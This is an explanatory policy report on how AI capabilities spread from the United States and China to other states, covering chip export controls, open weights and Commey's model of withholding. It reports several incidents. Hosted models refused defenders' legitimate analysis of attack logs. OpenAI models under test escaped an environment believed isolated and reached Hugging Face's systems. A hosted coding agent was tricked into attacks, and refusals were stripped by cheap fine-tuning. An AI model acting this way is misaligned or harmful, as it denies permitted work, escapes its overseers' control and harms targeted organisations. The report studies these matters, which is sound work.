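# Governing the spread of AI at its source or in the states that receive it

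## How AI capabilities pass from two states to all the others

Companies in the United States and China make almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People, firms and ministries elsewhere mostly get their AI from these two countries, by using services over the internet, downloading published models, or buying chips to run and train their own models. A government worried about what a foreign state might do with AI can restrict the technology before it leaves its country of origin, through rules on developers, publication and chip exports (source control). Or it can deal with the receiving government through agreements, assistance, pressure or deterrence (recipient engagement).

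A source state is one whose developers make frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) or whose law controls the chips those models need. In practice, the source states are the United States and China. Every other state is a recipient state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between "producer" and "dependent" states.

### Models, weights and the chips that run them

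An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each of its simple processing units acts on the others and hold what the model has learned. Developers produce the weights by training the model. In the main stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

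Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, though a service with millions of users needs a great many chips. Anyone who obtains the weights skips the cost of training and pays only for inference. The largest models still need more than a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold, so running the model takes multiple chips. A government can afford these chips if it can obtain them.

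A hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls. Users send it requests through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The provider can read and filter these requests, ban an account or block a country. These measures and the refusals that developers train into the model are its safeguards.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody may download, run and modify. Its developer cannot monitor what users do with it on their own machines, and users can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such a release has "no undo button", because copies can circulate indefinitely. Licence terms do little to make up for this lack of control. The paper's example is Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly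 used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Many developers of open-weight models also withhold their training data and part of their code, so a recipient can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and has to wait for the developer to publish a better one.

Developers commonly release models both through APIs and as open weights. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 were released through an API, and the next largest group was open-weight with no restrictions on use.

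### Seven routes into a recipient state

A state outside the frontier can gain a capability in seven ways, and a different control acts on each.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Control that acts on it | What it keeps if the control tightens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers from a model, under the provider's safeguards | The provider's access rules; government licences for foreign users | Past answers only |
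| Published weights | The model itself | The decision whether to publish | Every copy it has downloaded |
| Distillation | A model of its own with some of another's abilities | The provider's limits on bulk use of its answers | The model it has trained |
| Theft | The model itself, published or not | The developer's security | Every copy it has taken |
| Imported chips | Computing power on its own soil | Export licences and customs enforcement | The chips, while they last |
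| Rented chips | Computing power in another country | Rules on data-centre operators and their customers | Models it has trained and moved out |
| Its own training | A model that it fully controls | None of its own; chip limits raise the cost | The model and the skill to make more |

Government licences for hosted models are new. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

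Distillation can transfer abilities from a hosted model without its weights leaving the server. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs a better model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities to which a provider has restricted access.

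Theft would give a state a complete frontier model. According to the same report, no cases had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Few recipient states are likely to have such resources.

The main control on the spread of chips is American. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips despite these limits. A short-lived rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to much of the world. A state that cannot import chips may still rent them. Many of the supercomputers that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers are open to remote users through cloud services, so a machine's location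 does not determine who trains AI on it.

The routes also affect one another. For example, published weights can undercut chip controls, because a country that downloads a good model need not invest in the chips to train one, according to *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 analysis by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A control's effect therefore depends on how long the next-best route takes.

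### How concentrated developers and computing power are

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American institutions in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. South Korea had five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and China's Alibaba together accounted for 42. The count comes from a hand-picked database, so it is more useful as a ranking than as a full count. By Dror Poleg's tally of the same database up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

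Computing power as a whole is somewhat more spread out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power in AI chips shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Its own industry is far from closing the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

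About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the two source states, which is more than China has. It is spread across many countries, and no single recipient state comes near either source state, but the combined amount is large. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips, and 18% of that would be about three million. A frontier training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and running a downloaded model takes far fewer. New capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a recipient state's share can fall even as it gains chips each year. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a greater concentration than Epoch does, with two countries controlling about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. The difference may come from counting who controls the chips rather than where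 they are.

Concentration means that a few decisions can affect many countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the June 2026 order shows how fast one government can cut off users everywhere. Concentration also means that almost no recipient state can soon train a model to match the leaders.

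Hosting a company's headquarters gives a government less power than it might seem. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) sort positions in the AI supply chain by where the company has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions, with only one on Swiss soil, while Vietnam has one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither link by itself establishes government control. Taiwan is the clearest example, because its company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, yet American export rules strongly influence where those chips go.

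No single authority controls both source states. An order from Washington does not bind Alibaba or Moonshot, and Chinese companies now lead in open-weight releases. Shares of computing power indicate who can build new models, but they are a poor guide to who can use existing ones, because copying published weights costs almost nothing.

### Which dangers need a frontier model

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski reject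 the press's description of models "going rogue" and blame the humans who failed to set effective boundaries. On either account, the incident happened during testing at a frontier developer in a source state. New dangers of this kind appear first where developers train and test the strongest models, and a recipient state cannot produce them until it can train or steal such a model. But once others can download an equally capable model, anyone who runs it carelessly takes on the same risk.

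Misuse is harm that people do with a model, and a state can do it with access to one, even if it has no frontier developer of its own. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had tricked Anthropic's hosted coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Open-weight models have begun to carry out similar attacks in tests. British and American government evaluators had one such model, Kimi K3, attack a simulated, weakly defended corporate network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

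For biological and chemical weapons, the danger depends on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, and a model good enough to help novices make such weapons stays good enough after the frontier has moved on. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give this help. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds people back. Distance from the frontier matters more for cyberattacks, which are partly a race, because defenders with better models can find and fix the same vulnerabilities first.

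States also use AI openly in their own armies and police forces. NTIA listed target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and drone swarms among the military uses that open-weight models might serve, and noted that these models can run where network connections are poor and where developers cannot monitor them. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how much such models add to what a military could do without them. A state with an older model may be at a real disadvantage against a well-equipped enemy, but a model well behind the frontier may be enough for surveillance of its own population, who have no comparable system to counter it.

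### The question, and two answers to it

Controls on developers, on the publication of weights and on chips may cover most of the risk that recipient states pose, or the capabilities already in circulation may call for dealing directly with the governments that have them. The answer depends on which of these dangers one fears. Someone worried chiefly about loss of control will look at a handful of companies, while someone worried about a hostile intelligence service using an older model has many more places to watch.

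One view is that the spread of AI can be governed mostly at its source. Few companies can build frontier models and few can make the chips, so a rule at the source affects what all of the other 190 or so states receive, without negotiations with any of their governments. The most dangerous new capabilities appear at the frontier first. If controls delay their spread by a year or two, defenders can use the time to prepare, and the world will have learned to handle these capabilities by the time they reach other states.

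The other view is that too much AI capability has already left the two source states for control there to be enough. No one can recall published weights or the chips in foreign data centres, and several of the harms do not require the most advanced models. The two states do not act together, so one may publish what the other withholds. On this view, recipient governments decide whether their models are used for an attack, a weapons programme or policing, and anyone who wants to influence that decision has to deal with those governments or build defences against them.

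## How delay and substitutes decide what a control achieves

Controls at the source usually delay a state's access to a capability rather than prevent it permanently. The delay lasts until the state gets a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task, which it might build, buy, copy, steal or download. A control's effect depends on how long the delay lasts and what everybody else does in the meantime. The delay protects software makers, hospitals and power companies if they repair their systems before attackers get the capability; otherwise, the same attack does the same damage later. Delays also differ between actors. An intelligence service with money and skilled hackers may find a substitute in weeks, while the security staff of a small hospital may wait years.

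### Few developers, early action and one rule for everyone

The argument for acting at the source begins with the cost of training. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, lists the advantages this gives regulators. There are few companies to watch. The amount of computing used to train a model roughly predicts its abilities, so a government can demand tests before training ends. The data centres are physical, expensive and hard to hide.

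A rule on developers also limits people whom no agreement between governments would reach. If a developer holds back a model for three months, criminal gangs and lone hackers, as well as ministries, have to wait for it.

Acting early matters because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first in the most expensive models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Developers spend money on computing to reach a given level of performance, and improvements in chips and training methods keep raising the performance each dollar buys. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect).

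If a dangerous ability requires a fixed level of performance, the biggest spenders reach it first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals. A government that supervises the biggest spenders can therefore learn of most dangers before many others can reproduce them. By the time attackers have the ability, the biggest spenders have stronger models, which they can use to build defences.

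Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight addresses the worst risks "at least for a time", and they give exceptions. In biology, a stronger model may not help against a weaker one, because a better protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with an older tool. Some worrying tools also need little computing from the start, so a rule aimed at huge training runs would miss them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

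Others want controls that last indefinitely. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a plan of this kind by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. To keep terrorists and other malicious actors from ever getting a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down model weights, and technical safeguards would make models less helpful to attackers. For the rivalry between great powers, the three propose deterrence instead. Supporters of such plans worry that somebody will certainly try a massive attack, that one success could kill thousands or millions of people, and that nobody can reliably prevent it today. Toner accepts these claims but thinks the plan is wrong.

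### Why the delay runs out

Toner objects that a control can aim at two different things. What she calls a frontier target covers only the most expensive models of the day, which is enough for someone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing. A fixed-capability target means keeping a particular level of ability out of reach, for example so that a novice can't hack a power grid, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year.

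The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. They report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, close to the classifier's actual rate. Kembery cites an estimate that costs for AI models generally fell a thousandfold in five years, which is slightly faster.

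Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise require increasingly intrusive policing and produce worse and worse results.

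Limits on chips cannot fully stop the decline, because inventing a better algorithm often takes little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide to work out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at that scale takes far more chips. Chip limits should therefore slow the decline somewhat, though how much is not publicly known.

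Supporters of nonproliferation can answer that if a weapon might kill millions, it is much better for it to spread later. Toner partly agrees. She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", and she wants to lengthen it by using limited controls to delay general availability and better forecasting to give defenders earlier warning. She has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when she presses them, want open releases to wait a year or two, which is close to her own view. The remaining disagreement is over permanent controls and the surveillance they would require.

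Toner is not certain her strategy will work, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Whether defenders use the time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want governments to also work on reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

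Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium nuclear inspectors could track, and that openly available models are at most months behind the best. A government determined to prevent the spread anyway would have to restrict open weights, then hosted access, and perhaps research. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, through measures such as security testing for hospitals and screening of DNA orders.

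Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that finds vulnerabilities in other software. For years, programs such as fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have done this on a scale that no human could match. Anyone can download them, so defenders had the same tools as attackers. Defenders also had better access to their own systems, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

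The fuzzer precedent depends on defenders repairing what they find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) concludes that, in the months that followed, the new models sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to turn the flaw into a working attack. AI that speeds up the shared steps equally will therefore shorten the attackers' whole job by a larger proportion. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) adds that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers.

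This weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. It weakens the case for delay almost as much, because a head start does little for a hospital that never installs the patch. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) raises the questions of how much of the most important software could be fixed with months of private access to such a model, and what will never get fixed, but nobody has good figures for either.

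Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an executive order to a few companies takes one signature. They mean this as a criticism of the American government, but it also counts in favour of source control, because a second-best policy that a government can carry out may protect more people than a better one that it can't.

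Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities surprise even its developers. Thompson concludes that governments may have to keep some products off the market. He is right that nobody can prepare for a danger nobody has noticed, but a government also can't single out a model for such a danger until somebody has tested it, and testing takes time before release.

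A larger weakness of the claim that controls delay the spread of AI by only months is that the estimate applies when one source state imposes controls and the other doesn't. Open models trail the frontier by months partly because companies choose to publish them. If both source states withheld their best models, the gap would probably grow.

### Where restricted demand goes

People who cannot get a model from one supplier look for another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restriction can therefore move a risk without reducing it. Without open weights, most countries would depend on foreign cloud companies. Some users would turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do.

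The evidence for this is uneven. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. This shows that some buyers evade controls, but not that controls fail to reduce the total number of chips buyers obtain. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools, but it is far easier for an employee to open a banned chatbot than for a ministry to obtain a frontier model.

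His point about safeguards is stronger. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, so hosting a model does not by itself preserve its refusals. A provider can still close its fine-tuning service, but it cannot stop people from fine-tuning a copy they have downloaded.

Gomes concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says how much they do so depends on whether users have a supervised alternative. He would build checks into AI chips, under international oversight, so that model weights could circulate while the hardware recorded large training runs. Chips without such checks will stay in use for years, and a government could abuse the system to shut down computing it dislikes.

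Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States: if Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, universities and governments abroad would build on Chinese models. This is a good objection to restricting models that have a Chinese equivalent, but a much weaker one when no equivalent exists.

### Commey's model of who waits

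A recurring issue in these arguments is how long different people have to wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models these waits mathematically for a laboratory that must decide whether to release an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue substitutes; opportunistic adversaries, who mostly can't; and a scattered population of defenders. A hostile intelligence service in a recipient state is a sophisticated adversary.

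If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Commey assumes that these times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of getting a substitute in the next month is the same however long one has already waited. A single number, the rate λ (lambda), describes each group. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of still having no substitute after t years is

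e^(−λt)

Closing a slow route to a model achieves little while a fast one stays open, because the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose a state could expect to steal a comparable model once in four years (a rate of 0.25 a year) and to download one after a year (a rate of 1). Its total rate is 1.25, and its average wait is 9.6 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to 12 months.

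A company's decision to withhold a model can deny far more to one state than to another, depending on how soon each expects a substitute. A state that expects one in 5.5 months, the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag for open models on cyber tasks that Commey quotes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a rate of 12/5.5, or about 2.18 a year. If the company withholds the model, the probability that this state still lacks the capability a year later is about 0.11. For a state with a rate of 0.2, which expects to wait five years, the probability is 0.82.

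Commey warns that the lag between releases is only a proxy for how long a state must wait. A state also needs chips and staff to use what it downloads, and it may have faster ways to get AI than downloading it.

**When restriction favours the adversary.** Commey next adds up how long each group has the capability under restriction, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ (rho), the expected total is

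λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Under a restriction, a group's discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it gains access, so sophisticated adversaries get more time than defenders whenever their rate is higher. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. With his discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is about two months of discounted time. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them.

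Defenders sometimes lose access to AI models because of safeguards. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's investigators wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. Hosted commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This is one case, and Commey does not use it to estimate how often such refusals happen.

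Release is not automatically the better choice when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. In an example from Commey, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast but get five times as much use out of the model. After one year, release has still added slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability than to the defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

**The release threshold.** Everything else being equal, the faster adversaries find substitutes, the weaker the case for withholding. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the rate at which release becomes better. Imagine first that sophisticated adversaries could never get a substitute, and work out how much better off society would be with control than with release, all costs and benefits included. Divide this by the total harm those adversaries would do if they had the model from the start, and call the result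 θ (theta). The threshold is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Control is better below this rate and release is better above it. At Commey's discount rate, control is better for a state with a 5.5-month wait only if θ exceeds about 0.86, and for a state with a five-year wait only if θ exceeds about 0.36. If θ is 1 or more, for example because release would also enable much petty crime, control is better however fast the adversary is. If θ is zero or less, because the model is so useful to everyone else, release is always better.

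### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Such a window creates a real head start only if the defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, Commey shows that the probability of this is

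μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The term in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes. The next table illustrates the formula with the two states above. Only the defenders' rate of 2.5, equivalent to an average of 4.8 months, comes from Commey.

| Adversary's average wait | Defenders' average deployment time | Window | Chance that defenders are first |
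|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 4.8 months | 6 months | 0.48 |
| 5.5 months | 4.8 months | 12 months | 0.53 |
| 5.5 months | 2.4 months | 6 months | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 4.8 months | 6 months | 0.69 |

Doubling the length of the embargo barely helps against the faster adversary, because the outcome is usually decided before the extra time begins, but doubling the defenders' speed helps a lot. If repairs have not sped up since Mythos, as Aspen Digital reports, a longer embargo is a poor remedy.

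The exponential assumption allows a substitute to appear the day after the original, with the same probability as on any later day. Real competitors need time to train a model, so their releases probably cluster around the average delay. If the substitute always took exactly 5.5 months, defenders in the first row would succeed with probability 0.68 instead of 0.48. They could also rely on no substitute appearing before then, but would have no protection afterward.

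Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts. In their game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker, early release to the defender is the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulated cases. They calibrated the game with estimates from language models rather than a panel of experts. Commey says his model adds the adversary's independent search for substitutes and the defenders' coverage and speed of deployment. Defenders can get ahead much more easily when the attacker must wait for the laboratory's own release.

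### Four policies and 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, where a large gap between attackers and defenders causes disproportionate harm. He runs it with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of open access.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Share of combinations where it is best |
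|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with refusals built in | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the model hosted or restricted | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

The table's 43.6% is the share of combinations in which safeguarded release is best, not the probability that it is right. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges he chose, and no data show that the real world is equally likely to be anywhere within them. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it is best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Many of the leads are also tiny. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but its lead is negligible in 118 of them.

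The shares themselves are less informative than how they change with each input. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversaries' substitution. It falls further, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of open access rise. So two people who agree about how fast a hostile state can catch up may still disagree about release because one thinks open models are more useful.

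### What happened with armed drones

Armed drones are an older case of one supplier holding back while others began selling. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that began in 1987, commits its members to a strong presumption against exporting unmanned systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States applied this presumption to large armed drones such as the Reaper, which it sold to a few close allies. It turned down Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, among others.

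China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to both, and to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Nigeria. Turkey is a member, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than the limit. After failing to get armed drones from the United States, Turkey built its own and sold them to Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and many other countries. In 2020 the United States relaxed its reading of the rule for slower drones, partly because it was losing sales to China.

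American forces first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001, and Iraq was using armed Chinese drones by 2015. The American refusal to sell armed drones therefore contributed to a delay of over a decade for some buyers, but much of that delay came from the time other countries needed to build a good drone. Once they had built one, continued refusal mainly reduced Washington's influence over how buyers used their drones.

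For years a refused buyer had almost no chance of finding a substitute, then a very good chance as soon as a new seller appeared, so a constant rate of substitution fits this history badly. The same jump can happen with AI in a single day, when a company publishes a model comparable to one that another company has withheld. AI may be harder to hold back than drones because, as Commey points out, drones need factories, operators and maintenance, while anyone can copy weights. A drone maker can still refuse a particular customer or stop sending spare parts.

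Commey also looks at cheap drones in Ukraine, which gave a weaker army reconnaissance and precision strikes it could not otherwise have afforded. Both sides soon had them, so the early advantage shrank and each side had to spend heavily on defences against cheap attacks. Wider access to drones narrowed the gap between the armies but increased total destructive capability, and wider access to AI models could do the same.

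### People who have no substitute

Most people who might misuse a dangerous model would use one if it were easy to get, but they can't steal or train one. Their rate of substitution is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability. Measured a year later, the state with a 5.5-month wait gains only about 11% of it, because it would probably have had a substitute by then anyway.

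Restriction can therefore be worthwhile even when it does not affect the state that worries a government most. Commey considers a hostile state that already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the model does not reduce that state's capabilities, and it deprives defenders of a tool. The policy is justified only if the misuse it prevents among everyone else, plus any permanent losses from publication, outweighs the protection that defenders forgo. In his 2,048 combinations, controlled access is best in 2.5% of those with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. Varying the speed of sophisticated adversaries changes this share much less.

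The same reasoning supports putting safeguards on open models even though a skilled user can remove them. A state will remove the refusals, but a casual user may not bother. Commey assumes, as starting values, that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the defenders' benefit by 13%. A release decision would need measured figures.

The weak point in this argument is that opportunistic users lack substitutes only until somebody publishes one. When Moonshot or Alibaba releases a comparable model, the petty criminal can download it on the same day as the spy, and an American company no longer holds back either of them by keeping its own model private. Hardware may delay the criminal a little longer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small gang would have to rent computing power or wait for a smaller version. Many recipient governments are in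 much the same position as opportunistic users. Controls in the source states delay these governments the longest, but only until somebody publishes a model they can run.

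## Limits on exporting chips and on renting them abroad

A government that does not want to wait for others to publish a model can try to train its own, which takes thousands of advanced chips. American export law covers almost all of these chips, wherever they are made. The United States has used this power mainly to hold back China, and has treated many other states as places through which chips might reach it. The only rule that would have limited how much computing power most of those states could acquire for themselves never took effect.

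### How an American chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence, and for which destinations and customers. It sorts AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. They also cover chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if the chip's silicon area is small enough, because a designer could otherwise avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

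These limits date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which fixed flaws in the first version, from October 2022. The first version applied only to powerful chips that also exchanged data with other chips at high speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, says a manufacturer could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, for the Chinese market, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. According to CSIS, BIS also underestimated in the first version how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

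BIS puts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo, including China and recipient states such as Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Myanmar. BIS generally presumes that it will deny applications to export to these countries, while it decides many others case by case. Exports to a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence even if the delivery is to a third country. BIS restated this rule in June 2026, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

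Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can apply its export law to chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they never enter the country. TSMC depends on American tools, so a shipment of its chips from Taiwan to Thailand can need US permission. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to advanced chips "destined to any location worldwide", as quoted in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

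### Country quotas that never took effect

That extension was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial. Each other country, including India, Brazil, Poland and the Gulf states, got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

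The quota had large, deliberate exceptions. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. Companies that met BIS's security standards could build far more under separate allowances, and a government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington.

Allies also had obligations. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the final recipient in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the favoured group, including by renting them out over a network. For shipments above 253 million TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips were exported.

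SIA (2025), the American semiconductor makers' association, objected that BIS had promised to address only the most serious frontier risks, but the rule imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream products, regardless of the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster. The complaint about small clusters goes too far, since the rule allowed each buyer 1,700 chips. But SIA was right about the rule's breadth. A bank in Warsaw and a military laboratory in Central Asia would both have drawn on national quotas, which limited the quantity of chips, and quantity is a crude guide to how chips are used.

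Exporters did not have to comply with most of the changes until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026 but kept the worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. The US government therefore still claims authority over chips going almost anywhere, but no longer sets a general limit on what a recipient state may accumulate.

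### The rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies that could not import H100s could rent them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover selling computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access a path of least resistance for buyers shut out by the chip controls.

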